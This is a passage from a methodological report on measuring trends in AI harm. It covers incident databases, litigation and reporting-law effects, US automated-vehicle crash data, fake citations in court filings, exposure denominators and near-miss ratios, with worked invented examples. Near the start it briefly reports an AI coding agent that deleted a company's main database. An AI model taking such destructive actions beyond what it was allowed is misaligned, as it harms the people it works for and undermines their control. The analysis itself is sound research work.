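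The correction also depends on future backfill resembling past backfill. A one-off search like the one in Southeastern Europe breaks that pattern, which is a good reason to publish a range instead of a single figure. The 453 would still include near misses and leave out any harm that never reaches the database.

Where there are enough records, analysts should estimate completeness separately for each kind of harm. An AI coding agent reportedly deleted the software company PocketOS's main database on April 24, 2026, and the incident was in the AI Incident Database by the end of that month. A surgical navigation system allegedly contributed to a patient's stroke in June 2022, but the incident did not enter the database until 2026. Applying the same correction to both would overstate recent software failures and understate recent medical injuries.

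## Correcting for reporting effort, changes in law and growth in AI use

Sorting, linking and dating the records produces a list of distinct harm events, each in the right period. The list can still give the wrong trend, because it includes only the harms that somebody noticed and reported. The number of recorded harm events is still exposure × harm rate × detection rate. All three can change in the same year, and their growth factors multiply:

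| Invented data | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (conversations) | 10 million | 20 million | 2.00 |
| Harm rate (per million conversations) | 100 | 75 | 0.75 |
| Harm events | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1.50 |
| Detection rate | 10% | 15% | 1.50 |
| Recorded harm events | 100 | 225 | 2.25 |

Recorded harm can rise by 125% while actual harm rises by 50% and harm per conversation falls by 25%. In the AI Incident Database, a rise in the detection rate from 10% to 15.5% would produce the whole 55% increase for 2025 without any additional harm.

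Lawsuits, verdicts and reporting laws also raise or lower the detection rate for harm events, so removing governance records doesn't solve this problem.

### Lawsuits that prompt reports

The best measurements of this effect come from drug safety. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a database of suspected side effects called FAERS. Reporting is mandatory for manufacturers and voluntary for patients and doctors. Studies from the early 2000s estimated that the database captured only 1% to 10% of side effects, so a modest change in people's willingness to report can multiply the count.

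Isotretinoin, an acne drug, is an extreme case. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signal mining and analysis of adverse events associated with Isotretinoin*, found 5,278 FAERS reports of inflammatory bowel disease among people who took it. Legal professionals submitted 85% of them. About 86% of the reports date from 2009 to 2014, when patients were suing the manufacturers, and since 2018 there have been fewer than ten a year. Large cohort studies, which compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not, have found no increase in risk. Many of the people in the reports presumably did have bowel disease, but the lawsuits changed how often somebody blamed the drug and told the FDA.

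Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, measured how much litigation inflated another association, between the HIV drug tenofovir disoproxil and the death of bone tissue. They used the reporting odds ratio, which divides the odds that a report about one drug mentions a condition by the same odds for all other drugs. The ratio was 157.9 across all FAERS reports, but lawyers had supplied 84.5% of the cases. Among reports from health professionals, it was 6.33. In Canadian and Japanese databases, where lawyers solicited fewer reports, it was 6.24 and 10.5. The Canadian estimate is imprecise, but all three ratios are far below 157.9.

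Both of these checks could work for AI. An analyst can record who first made each harm public (a lawyer, a journalist, the company, a regulator) and recalculate the trend without the harms that came to light through a lawsuit. They can also compare countries with many AI lawsuits to countries with few. Excluding lawyers' reports doesn't fully solve the problem, since Qi and colleagues note that reports solicited by law firms can also arrive through consumers or manufacturers. It also discards real harms, so the recalculated trend can be used to test the original but shouldn't replace it.

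Litigation doesn't always have a large effect on reporting. *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting?* (Tippett and Chen, 2020) compared 412,901 FAERS reports on 28 groups of drugs with a year of law firms' television advertising and found no significant relationship between the amount of advertising and the number of reports. Lawyers filed 6% of all the reports, but their share was 0.6% for the median drug and 68% for testosterone.

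In Tippett and Chen's weekly model, reports were about 19% higher in the week after an FDA safety action and about 9% higher after media coverage. The model explained only 4% of the variation in reports, so these percentages are not suitable as general correction factors. Discounting every kind of AI harm by the same amount would be a mistake, because the adjustment matters most where lawsuits are concentrated, as with chatbots and self-harm.

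A wave of lawsuits can also hide other problems. *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals* (Brennan, 2019) describes an analysis in which two FDA officials classified 65% of 27,918 reports on the stomach drug metoclopramide as associated with litigation. Across FAERS, about 4% of the statistical warning signs appeared only after the officials removed such reports. Similarly, a surge of reports about chatbots would reduce every other AI harm's share of total reports, even if those harms were becoming more common.

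### Lawsuits that discourage disclosure

Legal risk can also lower the detection rate. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), published on the AI Incident Database's blog after the March 2026 verdict against Meta and Google, argues that liability deters companies from documenting harm. Plaintiffs can demand internal records, and a frank account of how a product hurt somebody would be valuable evidence, so the companies that understand AI failures best have a strong reason not to record them.

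McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make products safer while leaving no public record of the harm. Many companies already collect bug reports and user complaints without labeling them as incidents.

The argument is plausible, but it concerns incentives and doesn't measure how much disclosure has fallen. Companies were not sharing many incidents before the verdict either. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor rely mostly on the press, so a drop in company disclosure would have little effect on them. It would have more effect on an index that includes companies' own reports of misuse, such as the one from Trout and colleagues.

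Litigation can reveal some harms while discouraging voluntary disclosure of others. These effects can cancel out in the total but still change which harms get recorded. Suppose lawsuits reveal 2% of harms in one year and 6% in the next, while voluntary disclosure falls from 5% to 1%. If the two sources don't overlap, the detection rate is 7% in both years. But people usually sue over serious injuries, so the average recorded harm will look worse even if the average actual harm hasn't changed. Analysts could see this shift if each record included a field for the harm's first public source.

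### Reporting duties and breaks in a series

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) distinguishes mandatory reporting by organizations, voluntary reporting, and citizen reporting by the public and journalists. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC depend on citizen reporting. A new legal duty to report adds a source with its own detection rate, so the total incident count can jump when the duty begins.

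AI-specific duties were still narrow in May 2026, when Mengesha and colleagues reviewed them:

- The EU AI Act's duties cover high-risk systems and general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Reports on the first go to national authorities and reports on the second to the EU's AI Office, and neither has to combine or publish them.
- California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act apply to only a handful of developers of the most advanced models.
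- No other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports, or even encouraged them.

More reporting duties may follow. In June 2026, members of the US Congress introduced H.R. 9333, a bill meant to create a path to federal incident reporting, according to McGregor. Australia's planned regulator would also require rapid reporting of incidents, according to the OECD monitor.

These laws have probably had little direct effect on public incident counts so far, because companies report to authorities, not to the databases. That could change if an authority starts publishing the reports. An analyst should therefore record when a law passes, when companies have to start reporting and when the reports become public. Public incident counts are most likely to jump at the last of these dates.

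### What changed in the US crash data

Automated vehicles have a longer record of mandatory reporting. Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named companies to report certain crashes under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all of the driving within set conditions, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver remains responsible.

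The agency narrowed the order from June 16, 2025:

- A Level 2 crash no longer needs a report merely because a vehicle had to be towed. ETSC's *US weakens crash reporting requirements* (2025) predicted that companies would report fewer crashes as a result.
- For automated driving systems, companies can leave out minor crashes with expected damage of $1,000 or less, unless the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that this was meant to filter out many cases in which another driver hits a stationary automated vehicle.
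- When several companies are involved in a crash, usually only one of them has to report it.

NHTSA publishes the data from before and after the change in separate files. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, joined the files for automated driving systems and removed duplicates, which left 2,450 crashes through August 2026. Subtracting the crashes of 2021–2024 from the full totals gives a rough comparison:

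| Crashes counted | 2021–2024 | January 2025–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 828 | 1,622 |
| Injury or airbag deployment | 103 (12.4%) | 216 (13.3%) |
| Injury, airbag, or tow of the other vehicle | 119 (14.4%) | 265 (16.3%) |
| Injury, airbag, or tow of any vehicle | 243 (29.3%) | 809 (49.9%) |

Despite the narrower rules, the average rose from about 20 crashes a month, counting from the order's start in mid-2021, to about 81. The share of crashes with an injury or airbag deployment rose by only about one percentage point. It should have risen sharply if the new rules had removed a large share of minor crashes. If the real mix of crashes stayed the same, the rules removed about 7% of the records in the later period. That estimate is imprecise because it depends on only 103 crashes in the earlier period, and the first months of 2025 still fell under the old rules.

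The last row of the table is a misleading measure of severity. Companies often tow an automated vehicle because it cannot resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight. In 791 of the crashes Jang studied, only the automated vehicle needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did. Counting every tow as a sign of a severe crash makes the severe share appear to jump from 29% to 50%.

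When a reporting rule changes, the safest way to track a trend across the change is to count only events that both versions of the rule cover, such as crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment. NHTSA kept its rule that a system counts as involved if it was active within 30 seconds of a crash, partly because a large change would make trends harder to compare.

The share of crashes that companies detect can change even when the reporting rule stays the same. A company must report a crash it learns about from any source, including news articles and lawsuits. Automated driving systems usually record crashes in detail, but makers of Level 2 cars may not hear of a crash unless the owner complains. More lawsuits or better data connections in cars could therefore raise the Level 2 count even if the number of crashes didn't increase.

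### When a new law creates a new kind of harm

Changes in law can affect what counts as harm as well as whether it is detected. The OECD counts breaches of certain legal obligations as harm, so conduct that was not an incident one year can become one the next under a new obligation.

In one OECD entry from November 2026, an employee of South Korea's procurement agency uploaded photos of 189 committee members to ChatGPT. The explanation for the label includes a "breach of obligations under applicable law protecting fundamental rights". Disclosing personal photos can be harmful even where no such law exists, but under this part of the definition the same upload could count in one country and not in another.

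Suppose 40 employers use AI to monitor workers' emotions for two years, and a ban takes effect at the start of the second. An analyst who counts legal breaches as harm events would record none in the first year and 40 in the second, although the workers' situation has not changed. Applying the new standard to both years or to neither would give a flat trend. Applying it to both is better if the law recognized a harm that people were already suffering. The analyst can also code concrete effects, such as injury and financial loss, separately from legal breaches to see whether the trend depends on the breaches.

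### Incidents as a share of AI news

Growing press interest in AI raises the number of recorded incidents even if harm stays the same. The OECD corrects for this by dividing the number of incidents by the number of all AI-related news events its system detects. In a January 2026 presentation, OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was increasing while this share remained stable. As of November 2026, the OECD monitor's page states that incidents have "gone down as a share of all AI news".

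If newspapers cover every kind of AI event twice as thoroughly, reported incidents and total AI news both double, and incidents' share of that news stays the same. The share therefore corrects for general changes in attention, which the raw count does not. But total AI news includes product launches, investments and political debates, so it doesn't measure how much people use AI.

| Invented data | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
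|---|---|---|---|
| Harm events | 1,000 | 1,500 | +50% |
| Share of AI events that the press covers | 10% | 20% | ×2 |
| Incidents in the news | 100 | 300 | ×3 |
| All AI events in the news | 1,000 | 4,000 | ×4 |
| Incidents as a share of AI news | 10% | 7.5% | −25% |
| AI use (million hours) | 1.0 | 1.2 | +20% |
| Harm events per million hours | 1,000 | 1,250 | +25% |

The share of AI news about harm falls by a quarter, while harm per hour of use rises by a quarter. The share falls because companies and governments are generating more AI news of other kinds, so the decline is not evidence about safety.

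The correction also fails if attention to harm grows faster than attention to AI in general, as it might after a widely reported death or verdict. The share would then rise without any change in harm. The numerator also still includes lawsuits that the monitor has labeled as incidents.

Drug safety researchers make a similar adjustment. *Reported safety events from ultrasound enhancing agents* examines serious reports about substances that doctors inject to improve ultrasound images. These reports rose from 50 in 2014 to 350 in 2023, while serious reports in FAERS as a whole rose by 67.2%. At that rate, 50 reports would have grown to about 84, so general growth in reporting accounts for about 34 of the 300 additional reports, or 11.2%.

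Applying the same calculation to the OECD data would attribute all of the growth in incidents to growth in AI news, because incidents are a stable share of that news. This would probably remove some of the increase in harm along with the increase in attention. AI news grows partly because more people use AI, and wider use can also cause more harm.

Shares are also hard to interpret when they compare types of harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups media reports into 14 themes and classifies each theme's share of coverage as increasing, intermittent or declining. The shares sum to 100%, so a surge in deepfake stories will lower the other themes' shares. If privacy incidents grew from 100 to 130 while the total grew from 1,000 to 2,000, their share would fall from 10% to 6.5%.

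### Asking organizations directly

In the AI Index and McKinsey survey, which avoids the press altogether, the share of organizations with incidents stayed at 8%. Stanford HAI also breaks down that 8% by number of incidents:

| Number of incidents | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One or two | 42% | 29% |
| Three to five | 30% | 50% |
| All other answers (calculated) | 28% | 21% |

As a share of all organizations surveyed, those with three to five incidents rose from 2.4% to 4.0%. Whether affected organizations had more incidents on average depends on the last row. If the organizations in that row all had more than five incidents, and the other two groups averaged 1.5 and 4, the overall average would have risen only if the last group averaged fewer than about nine. The survey may also have reached different organizations each year, so it doesn't show that the same ones got worse.

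The survey answers still depend on whether organizations detect incidents, so better monitoring would raise the count. A new law could also turn an existing practice into an incident, because the survey uses the OECD definition. The 8% also does not adjust for how much organizations use AI, so if they used it much more in 2025, a stable 8% could mean that each use had become safer.

### Users, conversations and miles

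The right measure of exposure depends on how the harm happens. Mengesha and colleagues recommend specifying in advance who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and over what period. In their example on chatbots and self-harm, they compare harmful conversations with all conversations in which US users sought support on the subject. Dividing by all chatbot conversations instead would make the rate fall whenever people used chatbots more for cooking or programming.

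| Measure | Available figures | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Billions of people have used general-purpose AI since 2022 | Harms that develop in a person over time, such as dependency | Counts heavy and occasional users equally |
| Conversations | About 4 million US conversations seeking support over self-harm in 2024, and 12 million in 2025 | Harmful answers from chatbots | Relies on estimates; a conversation can be one message or thousands |
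| Miles | 170.7 million driverless miles for Waymo through December 2025, and 200 million by February 2026 | Vehicle crashes | Few operators publish mileage; some roads are riskier than others |

The choice of denominator can reverse the trend. If users increase by 50%, conversations triple and harm events double, then harm per user rises by a third but harm per conversation falls by a third. Both figures are correct, but harm per user is more relevant to a health service and harm per conversation to an engineer testing a chatbot.

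Miles are the most precise of the three because a vehicle can record them automatically. Jang reports that Teoh and colleagues used mileage data from the driverless taxi company Waymo and found that its cars were involved in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years. NHTSA's crash counts could not have produced this result because the agency does not collect mileage.

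Even when mileage is published, crash rates can depend on how the miles are divided among cities. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) matched 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026 with about 116 million miles in four cities. The average is 5.6 crashes per million miles, but the city rates range from 2.9 in Phoenix to 10.2 in Austin. Some of this gap may be artificial, because the study divided the miles by each city's share of Waymo's cumulative miles through December 2025. This probably assigns too many recent miles to Phoenix, where Waymo has operated for years, and too few to Austin, a newer market, which would overstate Austin's crash rate.

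For chatbots the uncertainty is much greater. Mengesha and colleagues give each estimate an uncertainty factor u, meaning that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. The change in the harm rate between two years depends on four estimates, harm and exposure in each year. If all four have the same u and their errors are independent, the uncertainty factor for the change is u². With u = 2, the harm rate would have to change by more than a factor of four to be clearly distinguishable from no change.

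In the self-harm example, the estimated rate fell from 60% to 33%, a factor of 1.8. Establishing a decline with 95% confidence would require a u below about 1.34, the square root of 1.8, for each of the four estimates. Errors that affect both years equally would cancel, so the requirement may be less strict. When the plausible range for harm or exposure spans more than a factor of 100, or experts cannot agree on one, Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate.

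## What lawsuits, regulatory actions and near misses reveal about harm

After separating lawsuits, regulatory actions and near misses from harm events, an analyst has a count of each. The analyst might take a rise in lawsuits as confirmation that harm rose last year, or a rise in near misses as a sign that it will rise next year. The reliability of each inference depends on how closely that count follows harm.

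### Lawsuits as evidence of harm

A lawsuit can be the most detailed public account of an AI harm. The complaint usually identifies the product, gives the date of the injury and describes what went wrong. If the case proceeds, the plaintiff can demand the company's internal records. According to White & Case's *AI meets the gavel*, wrongful-death claims remain the main basis for product liability suits against generative AI companies, and the alleged harms have recently widened to include deepfakes and intimate images shared without consent. Any of these court files could reveal a harm event that no newspaper had covered.

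How much a lawsuit makes public depends partly on how it ends. A settlement before trial can keep the most informative documents out of public view. In one leading wrongful-death case, the parties agreed in principle to settle on undisclosed terms.

The contents of lawsuits are a better guide to harm than their number. People sue when the law gives them a claim, somebody can pay for the case and the likely award justifies the cost. Someone who loses $300 because of a chatbot's bad advice will rarely sue, but a publisher that has had thousands of articles copied might.

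AI Law Wiki's *AI Litigation Trends Report 2026* (2026) summarizes an analysis of 168 AI cases in US federal district courts. The number of cases per year rose from 22 in 2024 to 94 in 2025, and OpenAI was a defendant in 71 of the 168. The consulting firm J.S. Held counted 42 new AI lawsuits from April to June 2026, 35% more than in the previous quarter. Copyright and content-creator cases were the largest group, according to its report *Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges Emerge* (2026). Several publishers can sue over the training of one model, years after the training took place, so growth in these totals is weak evidence that more users are being harmed.

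Collections of court cases also differ in scope. The GW Ethical Tech Initiative's *DAIL*, a database of AI litigation at George Washington University, adds cases as soon as its editors learn of a complaint. It includes some cases about statistics or data protection that may not directly involve AI. The Press Council of South Africa's *Beyond regulation* describes a collection of 500 cases, of which only 56 concern intellectual property and 92 concern the legal profession. An analyst comparing lawsuits with harm should first select the cases that allege the harm in question.

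### Negligent injuries and malpractice claims

*Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and Brennan, 1991) directly tested how well legal claims track harm in medicine. Physicians reviewed the records of a random sample of patients hospitalized in New York State in 1984, looking for injuries caused by negligent care. The researchers then matched the patients with statewide data on malpractice claims.

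| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Patients in the sample | 31,429 |
| Patients with negligent injuries | 280 |
| Patients with negligent injuries who filed claims | 8 (1.53% after weighting) |
| All malpractice claims found in the sample | 51 |
| Estimated negligent injuries statewide | 27,179 |
| Malpractice claims statewide | 3,570 |

The statewide totals give 7.6 negligent injuries for every claim, but Localio and colleagues warn that this ratio overstates the chance of a claim, because most claims in the sample did not involve what the reviewers considered a negligent injury. If 1.53% of the 27,179 injured patients filed claims, rather than the 13% the ratio might suggest, they would account for about 416 claims, or 12% of the statewide total, and the other 88% would concern something else.

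These percentages are imprecise because they depend on eight patients. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.53% is 0 to 3.2%, and at the upper end about 24% of claims would have matched a negligent injury. A claim without a match may still have had merit, since a hospital record can omit a mistake and reviewers can misjudge one. The Doctors Company's *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate* emphasizes that the reviewers found no evidence of medical injury in 26 of the 51 claims. As a malpractice insurer, the company has an interest in portraying claims as unfounded.

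If people injured by AI sue at a similarly low rate, an increase in that rate from 1.5% to 3% would double the number of suits over real injuries, even if the number of injuries stayed the same.

Researchers should not use the 1.53% figure to estimate the number of AI harms from the number of AI lawsuits. Hospitals in 1984 had a record of each patient's treatment and condition, whereas an AI company may have a user's conversations but not know what happened to the user afterward. The study's design is easier to apply to AI. Researchers could sample people who used a chatbot for medical advice, find out who was hurt and whether the advice contributed, and check which of them sued.

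### Court filings with invented citations

Fake citations in court filings are a useful test for AI because anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a cited case exists. Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, maintains the best-known collection, which counts court decisions. The defective filing is the harm event, and the decision is the governance event that makes it public.

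Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, with some exceptions for decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The collection is not meant to cover every fake citation, and its entries are dated by the decision, which comes after the filing.

| Date | Decisions in the database |
|---|---|
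| December 29, 2025 | 712 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 |

The first total is from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), which noted that about 90% of the decisions dated from 2025. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) called the growth in 2025 "an explosion of hallucination incidents". The trend seemed to have reversed by November 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gave 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributed the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

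Backfill could explain much of the decline. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. The database had 712 cases at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin must have added about 230 older decisions since then.

Comparing counts of the same age also casts doubt on the decline. In late May 2026, Charlotin said in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* that the list had reached a plateau of about 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. The first quarter had ended about seven weeks earlier, and its count later grew to 462. Robert reported the third quarter's count of 376 less than eight weeks after that quarter ended. That count is within the May range, so it may grow too. Charlotin's range was a round estimate, and a real decline is still possible, but the quarterly counts do not establish one.

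The database also omits any fake citation unless a judge, clerk or opposing lawyer catches it and the court writes about it. Judges who check more carefully will raise the count even if lawyers submit no more fake citations. In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filings to include a verification that the authorities they cite exist. The rule could reduce the number of fake citations while encouraging judges to look for them.

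Even databases that cover the same courts give different totals. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compared three counts of US cases from early June 2026: 1,058 in Charlotin's database, 889 on the legal research service Lexis and 797 on Westlaw, another such service. An automatic alert used to track the Westlaw cases had stopped working when Westlaw changed the wording of its warning notice, so anyone relying on the alert would have seen no new cases after the change.

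Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* reached 100 entries on October 28, up from the two or three cases Lee knew of in February 2025. But the tracker includes suspected and disputed cases, and it counts entries rather than unique judgments. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* proposes that the US judiciary publish totals of AI-related sanctions. This would give researchers an official count, though it would still omit fake citations that judges missed or chose not to punish.

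### Measuring fake citations directly

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested whether the models themselves had improved by giving the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models. It checked more than 8,000 case citations, counting one as invented if the case did not exist or if its name and reference did not match. The error rate was about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release in 2024. It then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025.

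The best GPT-4o release thus had an error rate about 95% lower than the early models, yet the number of known defective filings kept growing. More people were using AI to draft filings, and newer models put more citations in each document. Courts may also have become better at catching errors. The experiment cannot test Charlotin's explanation for the apparent decline in 2026, because it does not include that year's models.

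Auditing documents directly would avoid the dependence on judges. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 invented citations. Researchers could audit a random sample of each quarter's court filings in the same way to see whether the share of defective filings was rising or falling.

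The checking method has to be very accurate because real errors may be rare. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of references in a set of AI survey papers were fabricated. A second audit, using references taken from the papers' source files, found about 0.14%. Nearly all of the original figure came from mistakes in extracting and classifying the references.

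Automated checks of legal citations have a similar weakness. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a checking system based on GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, but its overall score of 55.0% implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. About a quarter of the test citations contained errors, so false alarms would make up a larger share of warnings in filings with fewer errors. The system also found mistakes in briefs written before lawyers had large language models. An audit therefore needs a baseline from before 2022 to separate the errors AI added from those lawyers were already making.

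### Enforcement and precaution

Regulatory actions respond to harm in two ways. One is enforcement, which addresses something that has allegedly already happened. In April 2026, for example, Florida subpoenaed OpenAI while investigating whether ChatGPT had played a role in a university shooting, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An analyst can link the subpoena to the shooting and measure the delay between them.

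Precautionary rules apply to companies whether or not they have hurt anybody. White & Case cites recent AI chatbot laws in California, Washington and Oregon as examples of state legislation aimed at generative AI companies. Known injuries may have influenced the legislators, but the laws also cover operators with no history of harm. Counting these laws as enforcement would treat industry-wide rules as evidence of particular injuries.

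Enforcement may lag behind harm, but agencies also open more cases when they gain staff, legal powers or political support. An agency that doubles its investigators could double its cases without any rise in harm. Comparing an agency's cases with the complaints it receives helps to reveal this, although publicity can also change the number of complaints.

Precaution is harder to interpret. Legislators may pass rules because they fear harm that never occurs, or because harm is already increasing. There can therefore be many rules when harm is high, and also when harm is low because the rules worked.

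Some rules on data breaches seem to have worked. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites research by Kesari on US state laws requiring companies to report breaches to attorneys general. These laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

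Such laws can increase the number of official breach reports while reducing harm to consumers. An analyst who treated both the new laws and the extra reports as signs of harm would get the direction of the trend wrong. A better approach is to compare the change in harm after a rule takes effect with the change over the same period in places that did not adopt it.

Even a count of AI reporting rules depends on how analysts define incident reporting. Mengesha and colleagues found AI-specific reporting duties only in the EU, California and New York. The published version of *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* also lists China and South Korea. China's rules require companies to report illegal content, and analysts might disagree about whether that is incident reporting or censorship.

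### Near misses and the accident ratio

The idea that near misses foreshadow serious accidents goes back at least to 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, proposed that for every accident causing a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. If such a ratio were stable, near misses would be very useful for measuring rare harm. Managers of a factory with one major injury a year cannot distinguish a 20% improvement from luck, but they can much more easily detect a fall from 300 near misses to 240.

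Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harm events. They also cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and less than 1% caused major harm. That is between four and five harmless incidents for each harmful one, and more than 80 for each one that caused major harm.

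These ratios differ too much for any of them to be used as a general conversion factor. They depend on the industry, on how serious an injury must be to count, and on which incidents people report.

Critics of Heinrich's ratio also argue that serious accidents often have different causes from minor ones. Fewer slips and falls do not make a chemical explosion less likely. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers, although the site's recorded injury rate had been low. Similarly, a drop in near misses involving voice-cloning scams would be weak evidence that an AI agent is less likely to damage a power grid.

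Wei and Heim cite research finding that reducing near misses can reduce harm. This is plausible when both have the same cause and a company removes it. Near misses and harm can also move in opposite directions, because a better safeguard outside the AI system turns harm events into near misses:

| Invented data | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted scams that would succeed without outside help | 1,000 | 1,000 |
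| Share that bank employees stop | 90% | 95% |
| Near misses | 900 | 950 |
| Harm events | 100 | 50 |

Near misses rise by nearly 6% while harm events fall by half. The ratio of near misses to harm events rises from 9 to 19, so an analyst who applied the first year's ratio to the second year would estimate 106 harm events instead of 50.

### Willingness to report

Counts of near misses are particularly sensitive to changes in reporting because a near miss leaves no injured person to complain. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots and other aviation workers report problems voluntarily, has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim attribute its success partly to the trust it has earned. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs the system and removes identifying details, and the regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone.

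If pilots trust the reporting system more, they will submit more reports about the same number of problems, so a total of 2 million reports does not mean that flying has become more dangerous.

A similar reporting system for US railroads has had much less success. Only 23 of about 800 companies took part, and some withdrew because they considered it ineffective. If another 23 companies of similar size and safety joined, the number of reports would roughly double without any additional danger. An analyst could avoid mistaking that increase for greater danger by following only the companies that took part throughout, though their employees' willingness to report might still change.

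When most events are already reported, changes in reporting can distort a trend less. According to one study, an estimated 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. If every collision were reported, the count would rise by only about 10% (1 / 0.91) with no increase in collisions. The AI incident databases have no comparable estimate for near misses, so an analyst cannot limit the possible effect of better reporting in the same way.

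Wei and Heim recommend that governments and industry consider AI reporting systems, and that people who report their own near misses not be punished for it. This should help engineers learn from problems, but a new system could also make near misses appear to surge, because the first few years of reports will mostly reflect how many people have started to participate.

### What an indicator would have to predict

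A lagging indicator changes after harm does and can confirm a trend, while a leading indicator changes before harm does and can warn of one. To test either, an analyst needs a measure of harm that does not come from the indicator. Lawsuits will always seem to track harm if the harm count consists mainly of injuries that lawsuits revealed. Regular audits of court filings would provide an independent measure of fake citations. For injuries to chatbot users, researchers could survey a representative sample of users or follow one over time.

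The indicator and harm may both rise simply because more people use AI, so a shared rise is not enough to show that the indicator is useful. A stronger test is to forecast harm twice, first from past harm and AI use, then from those two plus the indicator. The indicator is useful if the second forecast is consistently more accurate for periods that the analyst did not use to build either model.

Each indicator would also have to pass a more specific test:

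| Series | Possible use | What an analyst would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits over AI injuries | Lagging indicator | The share of injuries that lead to suits and the delay before filing are stable, or the analyst can correct for changes in them |
| Court decisions on fake citations | Lagging indicator | Courts catch a steady share of defective filings, and the analyst compares counts of the same age |
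| Enforcement actions | Lagging indicator | Changes in agencies' staff, powers and priorities do not explain the trend |
| Precautionary rules | Leading indicator of less harm | Harm falls after a rule takes effect, compared with similar places without the rule |
| Near misses | Leading indicator of more harm | For the same kind of system and failure, a rise in near misses per use comes before a rise in harm, with reporting and outside safeguards unchanged |

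Nobody has yet published the evidence needed to use lawsuits, regulatory actions or near misses as a general indicator of AI harm. Testing whether they track harm will take time, especially for lawsuits. If injured users typically sue two years later, an analyst who begins measuring injuries in 2027 cannot compare that year's injuries with the resulting lawsuits until 2029. The analyst would then need several more years to find out whether the relationship is stable.

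## Making the forecast and wording the question

A forecast of AI harm starts from an estimate of past harm, so any error in that estimate carries into the forecast. The example below applies all the corrections, in order, to an invented database. It has 300 records for year 1 and 450 for year 2, a rise of 50%.

### One dataset from start to finish

The analyst first sorts the records by type. Year 1 has 200 harm events, 40 near misses or hazards, and 60 governance events. Year 2 has 240 harm events, 70 near misses or hazards, and 140 governance events. Harm events rose by 20%, and governance events account for 80 of the 150 additional records.

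The next step is to link the governance events to the harms behind them. The 60 governance events from year 1 reveal ten harms that had no record of their own, all of which happened that year. The 140 from year 2 reveal 30 more, of which 20 happened in year 1 and ten in year 2. Counted by the date they happened, there were 230 harm events in year 1 and 250 in year 2, an increase of 9%.

Year 2 has had less time for backfill. If the list is 95% complete for year 1 and 80% complete for year 2, the final counts will be 242 and 313, and growth goes back up to 29%. If the list was also 80% complete for year 1 at the end of that year, it contained 194 harm events then, and comparing the two first counts, 194 and 250, also gives 29%.

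Better detection may explain part of the remaining 29% increase. If the detection rate rose by a tenth, say from 20% to 22% of all harms, actual harm grew by 17% (1.29 / 1.10). If AI use also grew by 40%, harm per use fell by 16% (1.17 / 1.40).

| Step (invented data) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all records | 300 | 450 | +50% |
| Keep only harm events | 200 | 240 | +20% |
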